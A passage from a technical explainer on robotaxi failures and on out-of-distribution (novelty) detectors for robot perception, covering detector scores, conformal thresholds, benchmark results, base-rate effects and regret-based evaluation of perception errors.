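Heavy rain caused similar problems in San Francisco on November 18, 2026. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) described a car that stopped in front of water spouting from the road and blocked one of the few lanes still open to other drivers. The city's mayor counted at least five Waymo cars stranded on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). One passenger's car stood at a flooded intersection for half an hour before Waymo staff remotely steered it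 into the right-hand lane. Waymo suspended service in the area that day and again on November 23, this time before the forecast storms arrived.

Stopping in front of deep water is much better than what the car did in San Antonio. If the car on Oak Street stopped on purpose, the fault was where it stopped. But some of the cars may not have stopped on purpose. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* described one as disabled, and Engadget wrote that the cars seemed "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. The two cases look the same in a video, but a car disabled by water has a different problem from one whose planner keeps it stopped.

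### What incident reports leave out

The second recall that Waymo filed on November 19 followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer directing traffic, and something then briefly hid the officer from view. The short account in The Straits Times is consistent with two opposite faults. The software may have dropped the officer's instruction too soon, much as Uber's software dropped the woman's earlier positions, or it may have kept following the instruction for too long. The repair could therefore be to make the software remember more or to make it remember less.

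Manufacturers also write the recall reports. The form has a field for the cause, but Waymo left the cause out of its reports on the towed pickup, the pole, the flood and the construction zones. The remedies offer some clues, since a company is unlikely to retrain its perception software to fix a planning rule. But a remedy reveals little if the company was unsure of the cause and changed everything at once, as Waymo did for construction zones.

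Incident counts are also hard to interpret. CNN found hundreds of cases in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres or struggled with obstacles, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The article also cites Waymo's data, which put its cars in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. Both figures can be true, but neither gives the rate of failure on unfamiliar scenes, because the first excludes unusual scenes the cars handled well and the second covers all driving, most of which is routine. Incident counts also leave out every false score that didn't change a car's route.

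To confirm the whole sequence from the lava story, an investigator would need the sensor data, the percept, the reward of each route the planner considered, and enough knowledge of the training data to judge whether the scene was new. The NTSB had unusually good access in the Tempe case, including a playback of the sensor data, but its published timeline gives labels and predicted paths without the classifier's probabilities or the planner's scores for each route. Companies rarely publish these scores, so researchers have traced how a false score changes a robot's behaviour mainly in experiments, where they can read the scores and run the same scene again.

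## How can a robot tell that an input is unfamiliar?

Even if Alice knew nothing about lava, she could keep Rob out of it by adding software that warns the planner when the ground ahead is unlike the training images. This software, called a novelty detector, computes a novelty score for each input and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Most detectors compute this score from numbers that the trained classifier already produces. They differ mainly in which numbers they use, and each kind fails on some inputs.

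### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest detector treats a low top probability as a sign of novelty:

novelty = 1 − (highest softmax probability)

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), even though they knew that softmax probabilities are a poor measure of confidence. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. But a detector only needs familiar images to get higher probabilities than unfamiliar ones, and they usually did. The AUROC, here the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, was 0.90 for the digit classifier tested on noise and 0.95 for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on photographs of scenes.

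This detector misses crusted lava, which in the earlier example got a probability of 0.96 for dirt, about the same as real dirt. The score also doesn't reflect how high the raw class scores are, because softmax depends only on the differences between them.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the raw scores instead. With f₁ to f_K as the scores of the K classes and log as the natural logarithm, the energy of an input is

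E = −log(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + … + e^f_K)

The largest score dominates this sum, so the energy is low when at least one class scores strongly. The scores 10, 9 and 8 give an energy of −10.4, while −8, −9 and −10 give +7.6, although softmax gives both sets the same percentages. Training raises the score of the correct class, which lowers the energy of familiar images, so a high energy suggests that an image is unfamiliar. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a familiar photograph a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

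The energy detector mistakes an unfamiliar input for a familiar one when the input produces a high class score. Hein and colleagues proved that the highest score usually keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data. The energy then falls without limit, so the detector treats the most distant inputs as the most familiar. Lava that strongly activates the features of dirt causes the same error, even if it is close to the training data.

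### Distance from the training data

Before it computes class scores, a network turns the image into a list of features, φ. A distance-based detector compares these features with those of the training images. For each class c, it stores the mean μ_c of the training features, and it also stores one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around their class means. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

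D² = min over c of (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

A robot can measure how far an input's features are from its training data, relative to the spread of that data. A small deviation counts heavily if the training features hardly vary in that direction.

Take the earlier network with two features, whose last layer uses only the first. Suppose it has seen four dirt images with features (2, 0.2), (4, 0.2), (3, 0) and (3, 0.4). Their mean is (3, 0.2). The first feature has a variance of (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, the second has a variance of (0 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.04)/4 = 0.02, and the two don't vary together. Four grass images have the same features except that the sign of the first is reversed, so the shared covariance is the same. The squared distance to dirt is therefore

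D² = (φ₁ − 3)²/0.5 + (φ₂ − 0.2)²/0.02

| Image | Features | Top softmax probability | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | (2, 0.2) | 0.92 | 2 |
| Dirt | (4, 0.2) | 0.99 | 2 |
| Dirt | (3, 0) | 0.97 | 2 |
| Dirt | (3, 0.4) | 0.97 | 2 |
| Crusted lava | (2.8, 1.1) | 0.96 | 40.6 |

Only the Mahalanobis distance marks the lava as unfamiliar. The lava's softmax probability is in the middle of the range for dirt, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 0.08 + 40.5, about twenty times that of any training image. Straight-line distance would also miss the lava, which is 0.92 from the mean, while two of the dirt images are 1.0 from it. The Mahalanobis distance is large because the second feature, which the last layer does not use, hardly varies on familiar terrain.

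A thicker crust could make both detectors miss the lava. If it lowered the second feature to 0.3, D² would be only 0.58, and the lava would seem more typical of dirt than any of the dirt images. A distance-based detector can use only the differences that the network's features preserve.

The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that each class forms a single cloud. If some of Alice's grass images show green summer grass and others show brown winter grass, the class mean may lie in a gap between the two groups, and an unfamiliar input that lands in the gap gets a low novelty score. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this by measuring the distance to the k-th closest training image, without assuming any shape for the class. But the robot then has to store the training features and search them for every new image.

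Many recent detectors rescale each feature vector to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis distance. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) builds its own score on this version, called Mahalanobis++.

### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. As D'Amour and colleagues found, such networks disagree more often on unusual images, so disagreement suggests novelty. A common measure is the mutual information

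I = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly. If one network gives dirt and grass probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average prediction is 0.5 and 0.5. The mutual information is then 0.69 − 0.33, or about 0.37. If both networks give 0.5 and 0.5, it is zero. This lets the detector distinguish an unfamiliar patch from a familiar one that really is half dirt and half grass.

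An ensemble fails to flag an unfamiliar input when all its networks make the same mistake on it. D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers often gave the same wrong answers, and the drift that Kang and colleagues found would move all the networks' predictions towards the same class frequencies.

Even so, ensembles have done well in some tests relevant to robots. The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) reports that ensembles performed strongly when Henne and colleagues compared uncertainty methods for safety-critical image classification. In a driving simulator, Michelmore and colleagues found mutual information promising as a warning of an approaching crash. But an ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as a single network.

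### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Engineers train it on familiar images, so it should rebuild those well and others badly. With K pixels x_k in the original and y_k in the rebuilt image, the usual novelty score is the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/K) Σ (x_k − y_k)²

This detector doesn't depend on the classifier's features, so it can respond to something the classifier ignores. But pixel differences are a poor measure of what matters in an image. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that a one-pixel shift can produce a high error even if the autoencoder reproduces familiar images perfectly. The detector is also likely to miss unfamiliar images that are very plain. A smooth grey surface has so little detail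 that an autoencoder may rebuild it well without ever having seen one.

Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, show another weakness of the error. They added noise to one copy of a road photograph and brightened another. The mean squared difference from the original was almost the same for both, at 91.7 and 90.6, although the brighter copy looks much more like the original. The structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and structure within small windows, was 0.64 for the noisy copy and 0.98 for the brighter one, where 1 is a perfect match.

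### Training with example outliers

Engineers can also collect unfamiliar images and train the network to treat them differently. Liu and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

(max(0, E_in − m_in))² + (max(0, m_out − E_out))²

The first term penalises a familiar image whose energy E_in is above a limit m_in, and the second penalises an outlier whose energy E_out is below m_out. The researchers took the outliers from a large collection of small web images, excluding any that also appeared in CIFAR. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and tested the CIFAR-10 classifier on six other image collections. On average, it accepted 51.0% of unfamiliar images as familiar with the softmax score, 33.0% with the energy score, and 3.3% with the energy score after training on outliers.

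Like an "other" class, this detector can still miss an unfamiliar input that is unlike any of the outliers. Lee and Kang measured a related problem in detectors fitted to outliers after the classifier has been trained. Researchers usually fit such a detector on half of an outlier collection and test it on the other half. Lee and Kang also fitted detectors on some collections and tested them on a different one, which is closer to what a robot would face. The table gives the AUROC averaged over several networks.

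| Training images | What the detector fits | Same collection | New collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| ImageNet | 13 summary quantities | 0.921 | 0.902 |
| ImageNet | A weight for every feature | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | Nothing | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 summary quantities | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| CIFAR-100 | A weight for every feature | 0.945 | 0.747 |

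In the last row, the detector that scores best in the usual test does worse on a new collection than a detector that fits nothing. Lee and Kang conclude that it had mostly learned to recognise a particular collection instead of novelty. The common practice of choosing a single constant on a separate outlier collection did not inflate the results.

Training a detector on outliers doesn't guarantee the best results. *RankOOD* (2025) describes a detector based on class rankings. For two of the three training sets, it beat every outlier-trained method in the paper's comparison when the test images were very different from the training classes.

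### Setting the threshold

Alice can set a threshold without any unfamiliar images by using the conformal method. She sets aside n familiar images that she has used neither to train the classifier nor to fit the detector. She computes their novelty scores, sorts them from lowest to highest, and takes as her threshold the score in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the highest false-alarm rate she will accept. With 99 images and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the detector raises an alarm whenever a new image scores above the 95th.

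The method guarantees that a new familiar image causes a false alarm with probability at most α. The proof requires only that the new image and the 99 held-out images be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. It causes an alarm only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. Ties can only lower this rate. To guarantee 5%, Alice needs at least 19 held-out images, because with fewer, k is larger than n and the detector can never raise an alarm.

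The guarantee holds only on average, across familiar images and possible held-out sets, so false alarms could be much more common at dusk than at noon. It also fails if the held-out images aren't representative. For example, 99 frames from one short video may show only two or three scenes. Sinha and colleagues warn more generally that confidence measures are hard to keep calibrated when conditions change.

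The conformal method does not guarantee a limit on how many unfamiliar inputs a detector misses. If the detector's score were a random number unrelated to the camera image, the method would still limit false alarms to 5%, but the detector would miss about 95% of unfamiliar inputs.

### A robot that slowed down in unfamiliar places

*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes an early robot that used a novelty detector to choose how to drive. A neural network predicted from camera images whether possible movements would lead to a collision, and an autoencoder checked whether each view was familiar. The robot used the collision predictions if the view was familiar and otherwise reverted to a safe, slower way of driving.

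*Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, Richter's 2017 thesis, describes a robot that drove 50% faster than a safe baseline policy in familiar types of environment. In new places, it could drive cautiously while collecting training data. It could start without any training and gradually add to the types of place it recognised. The robot labelled its own experience, so people didn't have to label each image.

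Richter and Roy chose an autoencoder partly because they doubted that ensembles and similar methods would give accurate uncertainty on inputs very different from the training data. According to Chen and colleagues, Richter and Roy set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the reconstruction errors on the training images. DataEval's *Out of Distribution Data*, the documentation for a software toolkit, describes a similar default. An autoencoder often reconstructs its training images better than new ones from the same place, so this threshold may cause false alarms on more than 1% of familiar views. Setting the threshold with held-out images would avoid that problem.

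Richter and Roy ran their experiments with a model car in hallways, where the scenery was regular enough for an autoencoder to learn. Chen and colleagues report that Richter and Roy expected pixel errors to work less well when the training images varied more, as they do on real roads.

### Results on similar and dissimilar images

Researchers usually compare detectors on photographs, treating the 1,000 ImageNet classes as familiar. Like Liu and colleagues, they set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, which fixes the false alarm rate at 5%, and report the share of unfamiliar images that are also accepted. They call this share the false positive rate at 95%, or FPR95, because they count "familiar" as the positive result. For a robot trying to detect unfamiliar inputs, however, it is a miss rate.

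*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) follows the common division of test sets into "near" and "far". The near sets (SSB-hard and NINCO) contain new classes that resemble ImageNet classes. The far sets (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O) contain images that differ more from ImageNet.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong ImageNet classifier. They also built a harder near set from 655 photographs in ImageNet's validation data. Each photograph had an ImageNet label but showed something outside the 1,000 classes. For example, one showed a Denison barb, a small fish, but was labelled as an electric ray. The table gives the best result on each set.

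| Test images | Group | AUROC | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 0.998 | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 0.988 | 5.8% |
| Textures | Far | 0.941 | 21.2% |
| NINCO | Near | 0.967 | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 0.927 | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near | 0.842 | 65.0% |

The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best detector for each set after seeing the results, whereas a robot's engineers have to choose one beforehand. Some older sets contain images of familiar classes, which makes a detector look worse when it correctly accepts them. But on the hardest near set, even the best detector missed about two out of three unfamiliar images.

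Larger classifiers helped only modestly with these images. The lowest miss rate was 80.2% for ResNet-50, which has 26 million parameters, and 64.4% for DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion. People also find such cases hard. Expert annotators had marked 474 validation images as belonging to no ImageNet class, but Rozumnyi and colleagues' annotators later found an ImageNet class in 41.6% of them.

No single detector was always best. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares several on ResNet-50 with the three far sets:

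| Detector | Average AUROC | Average missed | Missed on iNaturalist | Missed on Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.852 | 51.5% | 43.3% | 60.9% |
| Energy | 0.895 | 38.4% | 31.3% | 45.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.743 | 62.9% | 73.8% | 42.8% |

The plain Mahalanobis distance was worst on average but best on textures. Rescaling the features seems to make it much more reliable. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' test on their new set, rescaled versions had the lowest miss rate for six of the eight classifiers, though the next-best detector was often close.

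### Finding the unfamiliar part of a scene

These benchmarks give one score to a whole photograph, but a robot also needs to locate the unfamiliar part of the scene. A small hazard can have little effect on an image's average error. In one of Chen and colleagues' 9,600-pixel road images, an unfamiliar object that covered 1% of the image and whose pixels had ten times the usual reconstruction error would raise the average by only 9%, which could easily be within the normal variation between familiar images.

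Scoring small patches separately avoids this averaging. Alice can still use the conformal method if she scores each held-out image by its highest patch score. A threshold set this way guarantees that at most 5% of familiar images will contain a flagged patch.

Chen and colleagues tried to make a detector that ignores irrelevant parts of the scene, such as clouds and shop signs. Their software maps the pixels that most affect a network's steering predictions, and an autoencoder then reconstructs this map instead of the original image. They trained it on road images from California and tested it on 500 more and on 500 images from an indoor track for model cars. The average similarity between the map and its reconstruction was about 0.7 for the roads and almost zero for the track, and the detector flagged all 500 track images as unfamiliar.

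This was an easy test, since an indoor track looks very different from a public road. The method might also miss a new obstacle on a familiar road. If the steering network doesn't respond to the obstacle, the obstacle won't appear in the map that the autoencoder receives.

Off-road robots can learn from their own driving what is familiar. *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020) proposes doing this with images from more than one kind of sensor.

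Other monitors check for perception errors directly. Rahman and colleagues describe a system by Rabiee and colleagues in which a second network learns to find image patches where an obstacle detector fails. In another system, Ramanagopal and colleagues compare the two views from a stereo camera and check for objects that disappear between frames. If an object is detected in only one view, the detector may have missed it in the other. But if the detector misses an unfamiliar object in both views in every frame, these checks will find no inconsistency.

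### Asking a vision-language model

Some vision-language models, such as CLIP, turn an image and a phrase into lists of numbers that are similar when the phrase describes the image. A detector can compare an image with the names of familiar classes and with a list of other things it might show. With a = e^(similarity/0.01) for each name, the familiarity score is

s = (sum of a over familiar names) / (sum of a over all names)

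Suppose an image of lava has a similarity of 0.25 to "dirt path" and 0.27 to "lava", and no other name is close. The ratio of the two values of a is e² ≈ 7.4, so s is 1/(1 + 7.4), or about 0.12, and the detector flags the image. Without "lava" on the list, s would be close to 1. The list has to include a name close to the unfamiliar object, but a language model can suggest thousands of names, so Alice doesn't have to think of it herself.

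Rozumnyi and colleagues tested several lists with eight vision-language models on their 655 difficult photographs.

| Unfamiliar names on the list | Average missed |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven ordinary scores) | 77.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike the familiar classes | 74.6% |
| 500 outlier categories from a language model | 70.2% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the familiar classes, from a language model | 58.6% |
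| The correct names of the unfamiliar objects | 13.8% |

The models could separate most of the images when the list contained the right names, so the main difficulty was producing a good list. For a terrain robot, this suggests asking a language model to name surfaces that resemble dirt or grass, instead of choosing words as different from "dirt" and "grass" as possible.

Vision-language detectors also do much better on dissimilar images. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) missed 18.2% of unfamiliar images on Textures, with an AUROC of 0.967, and 60.9% on NINCO, with an AUROC of 0.842. The best detector for EVA02-L, a classifier trained on the familiar classes, missed 16.9% on NINCO, so a vision-language model isn't necessarily better than such a classifier. However, the two studies used different models.

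The delay depends on how the robot uses the model. If the list of names is fixed, the software can process it in advance, so each new image needs only one pass through the image network and some quick comparisons. Smaller networks generally run faster but may miss more. With the list of close relatives, CLIP-B/16 (150 million parameters) missed 73.4% of the difficult photographs, while SigLIP2-g (1.9 billion) missed 51.3%.

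A robot could instead prompt a generative model to describe anything odd in the scene. This needs no list, but it is usually slower because the model produces its answer one piece of text at a time. If the answer took two seconds, a car at 45 mph would travel about 40 metres in that time, nearly the distance Uber's test car needed to stop within its braking limits. A terrain robot at walking pace would travel less than 3 metres.

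## Why can a good novelty detector still leave a robot making bad decisions?

Suppose Rob has a detector that flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and only 5% of familiar ones. No detector in the last section did that well on the near test sets. His camera takes 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and one frame in 10,000 shows something unfamiliar. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, but it seems plausible for a robot that mostly works in familiar places.

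| Frames | Number per hour | Alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Familiar | 35,996 | 1,800 |

Only about 0.2% of the alarms are real. If π is the share of frames that are unfamiliar, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Raising d to 100% barely changes the result, because the false alarms come from the 35,996 familiar frames. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Setting a threshold that strict with the conformal method requires at least that many held-out familiar images, and the detector would also miss more unfamiliar ones. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

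### Frames that fail together

One remedy is for Rob to react only when the detector flags three frames in a row. If the detector's errors were independent, a run of three false alarms would start at about one frame in 8,000, or 4.5 times an hour. The detector would flag all of the first three frames of an unfamiliar patch 86% of the time, and waiting for the third would delay Rob's reaction by 0.2 seconds.

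But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. If false alarms come in runs of 20 frames, there are 90 runs an hour, and every one passes the three-frame rule. Smoothing then helps by cutting the interruptions from 1,800 an hour to 90, but that is still far more than 4.5.

Misses also come in runs. A lava patch might stay in view for 36 frames, and if the detector's features don't separate it from dirt, the detector will miss it in all 36. A 5% miss rate could mean that one patch in twenty never causes an alarm. If unfamiliar frames arrive 36 at a time, Rob meets one unfamiliar patch every ten hours and gets 900 runs of false alarms in the same period.

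Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers usually train a perception model on shuffled images from many trips in varied weather, but a vehicle on one trip will probably meet only one kind of weather. False alarms or misses may therefore last the whole trip. They consider detecting harmful shifts a largely open problem when inputs can't be assumed independent. Some monitors are designed to catch lasting faults. Rahman and colleagues describe one that predicts an object detector's average precision over a sliding window of images, so it tracks a decline in performance instead of judging each frame alone.

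### What familiar images cannot teach

Better engineering might lower the error rates, but there are also objections in principle. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether an algorithm that sees only familiar examples can learn to detect unfamiliar ones, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends their results. They call detection learnable if some algorithm satisfies

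average of [R(hₙ) − R(h*)] ≤ ε(n)

where hₙ is the detector that the algorithm builds from n familiar examples, h* is the best detector available to it, and R is the expected error on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The bound ε(n) must shrink to zero as n grows, and the same bound must hold for every situation the robot might face.

Detection is not learnable in this sense if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose crusted lava and dirt produce identical images. Any detector must then treat them alike. If errors on lava have weight α and errors on dirt have weight 1 − α, accepting all such images gives a weighted error of α, and rejecting them all gives 1 − α. The better choice depends on α, which in practice depends on how much lava Rob will meet. Alice can't learn that from photographs of dirt, however many she collects.

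Removing the overlap does not always make detection learnable. For detectors built from fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images form a finite set, but there are about 10^1,888 possible greyscale images of just 28 by 28 pixels, so the theorem doesn't imply that any practical amount of data would suffice.

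Detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. This fits the much better scores that detectors get on test sets far from the training data. But Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that this theory is more pessimistic than practice warrants. Fang and colleagues require a single bound on the amount of data needed in all situations. If that amount may vary by situation, several of the impossible cases become learnable, and Garov and Chaudhuri give algorithms for those. Under this weaker guarantee, Alice's detector may become reliable with enough images of grass and dirt, but the number she needs can depend on which unfamiliar things Rob will meet.

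### Unusual, uncertain or new

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that feature distances measure whether an input's features are unusual, while softmax and energy scores measure whether the classifier is unsure of the label. Neither kind of score gives the probability that the input came from outside the training distribution.

Researchers trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, and they then showed it dogs. Its training had not required features that separate cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Uncertainty scores can also make the opposite error and flag familiar inputs as unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so uncertainty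 about the label is justified even when the photograph is familiar. The scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues tested how much a better score could help by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even with features from a very large pretrained model, this classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on new classes that resemble ImageNet's. Ordinary detectors did worse, partly because they couldn't identify which features mattered. Choosing the most useful features for a known set of unfamiliar images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but features chosen for one set made detection worse on others.

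An ensemble's networks come to agree as they train on more familiar data, because the uncertainty about which model is right shrinks. But unfamiliar inputs don't become rarer, and in one of Li and colleagues' tests, detection got worse as the training set grew.

Modelling the familiar data perfectly is not enough either. Li and colleagues give an example with a single measurement. It follows a bell curve centred on 0 for familiar inputs and on 2 for unfamiliar ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that models the familiar curve exactly gives −2 and +2 the same novelty score, although +2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC is 0.86. Ranking inputs from low to high gives 0.92, but choosing that ranking requires knowing on which side the unfamiliar inputs lie.

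Rob needs to know how many times more likely an image is among unfamiliar inputs than among familiar ones, and the base rate of unfamiliar inputs. If an image is 1,000 times more likely among unfamiliar inputs, and one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, the chance that this image is unfamiliar is only about 9%.

Detector builders can reasonably reply that an imperfect stand-in can still be useful. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, and that an "anything else" class can work if its examples resemble what the robot will meet. A vision-language detector with a good list of unfamiliar names partly makes the comparison they ask for, because its pretraining covered many things outside the familiar classes. Some bad results also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces a failure on one benchmark to a class that the model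 had been trained on but the benchmark counted as unfamiliar. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. However, the paper presents its finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, and correcting a benchmark wouldn't help a detector separate those cats from those dogs.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Alice may not care whether an image is unfamiliar if the classifier still labels it correctly, as it may with grass at dusk. Li and colleagues found that one kind of training on outliers lowered a classifier's accuracy on shifted versions of familiar images by more than 10%, so training a robot to detect novelty can make it more likely to mislabel familiar things that look different.

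Guérin and colleagues propose that a monitor should detect inputs on which a particular model is wrong, which they call out-of-model-scope. If f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one, the ideal monitor raises an alarm exactly when f(x) ≠ Ω(x). Unlike novelty, being out-of-model-scope is clearly defined for every input with a correct answer, and which inputs qualify changes when engineers replace the model.

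Researchers simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the known labels to flag every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones. Across 18 experiments with new classes, this detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. The errors it missed were on familiar images. It caught even fewer when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

This problem is much worse on a robot, because Rob's camera would see a far smaller share of unfamiliar images than test sets contain. If his classifier mislabels 6% of familiar frames, it makes about 2,160 errors an hour on them. A perfect novelty detector would flag the 3.6 unfamiliar frames per hour but miss all the errors on familiar frames, so it would catch less than 0.2% of the total errors.

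Which detector looks best also depends on whether the goal is to detect novel inputs or the classifier's errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that they ranked differently on the two tasks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 and found that misclassified familiar images lowered the scores of detectors based on the classifier's output the most. A novelty test counts an alarm on such an image as a mistake, even though the alarm warns of a wrong label.

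The dispute is partly about testing, since Guérin and colleagues say that most novelty detectors can serve as error monitors without modification. They also found that fitting one monitor without the training images the classifier got wrong raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to vision-based aircraft landing, keeps both novelty and error as targets but requires them to be separated. That seems right for Rob too. Every label the classifier can give lava is wrong, so novelty and error coincide on lava, and Alice can't collect examples of errors on terrain she has never thought of.

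An error count still treats all errors alike, even though the classifier overvalues a cell by 0.3 when it labels grass as dirt and by 10.1 when it labels lava as dirt.

### An unfamiliar bird and an unfamiliar tree

Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a perception error by its effect on the whole robot. In their example, a delivery drone that fails to detect a nearby tree is far more likely to collide with something than one that fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed. A score computed from the image alone may not reflect this difference in risk.

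*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) applies this idea to software that predicts how other road users will move. A car may still drive well if its software wrongly predicts that parked cars will turn, but it may hit a stranded truck if the software predicts that the truck will move off. The paper describes two ways to identify the errors that lead to bad decisions.

Farid and colleagues' task-relevant test compares the reward the robot received with the rewards it predicted while planning. It reports a failure when

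actual reward < Q_p(predicted rewards)

where Q_p is the value below which a fraction p of the predictions fall. If a drone predicts 100 possible outcomes and p is 5%, the test reports a failure when the actual reward is lower than about the fifth-worst prediction. An error about a distant bird doesn't change the reward, so it causes no alarm.

Regret instead compares the robot's plan with the best plan in hindsight:

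regret = max over a of R(a) − R(â)

Here â is the plan the robot carried out, a ranges over the plans it could have chosen, and R scores each plan against what the other road users actually did. Nakamura and colleagues found that raw regret can be misleading across different scenes. In one simulation, a collision with a stopped truck had a regret of 11.4 and an aggressive swerve at an intersection had 11.7. They therefore convert rewards into probabilities:

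P(a) = e^R(a) / Σ e^R(a′)

where the sum runs over all candidate plans. Generalised regret is the highest P(a) minus P(â). It came to 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve.

A drone can fly straight for a reward of 10 or make a detour for a reward of 8, with a penalty of 100 for a collision. A bird and a tree both get a novelty score of 40. These numbers are invented, but the regrets follow from the formulas.

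| Object | Plan chosen | Reward received | Best reward | Regret | Generalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant bird | Straight | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant bird | Detour | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0.76 |
| Tree on the path | Straight | −90 | 8 | 98 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, the robot does worse because it responds to an alarm that didn't matter. The row also shows a weakness of generalised regret, which can't exceed 1 and so makes a needless detour look three-quarters as bad as a crash.

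The same rewards determine when an alarm should change the plan. If q is the chance that there is a tree ahead, flying straight has an expected regret of 98q and the detour has 2(1 − q), so flying straight is better on average when q is below 2%. When 0.2% of alarms are real, a drone with no other information would do better on average to ignore them, even if every unfamiliar object were a tree in its path.

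### Sorting failures by regret

Nakamura and colleagues compared these measures in 96 simulated 20-second driving scenes. They selected the 20 worst scenes by regret and the 20 worst by average displacement error, which is the average distance between predicted and actual positions. The two sets overlapped by only 35%. In one scene with a high displacement error, the software kept predicting that a faraway vehicle would change lanes.

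Farid and colleagues' test reported a failure in all 96 scenes. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the predicted rewards were wrong everywhere because the simulated drivers behaved very differently from those in the training data. If so, the test works worst on the most unfamiliar inputs.

They then retrained the predictor on different selections of scenes and measured the car's total collision cost in scenes they had held back.

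| Scenes used for retraining | Cost in 3 high-regret scenes | Cost in 17 low-regret scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.83 | 0.41 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.49 | 0.67 |
| 20 at random | 7.21 | 0.50 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.76 | 0.40 |
| All 76 available | 1.18 | 0.49 |

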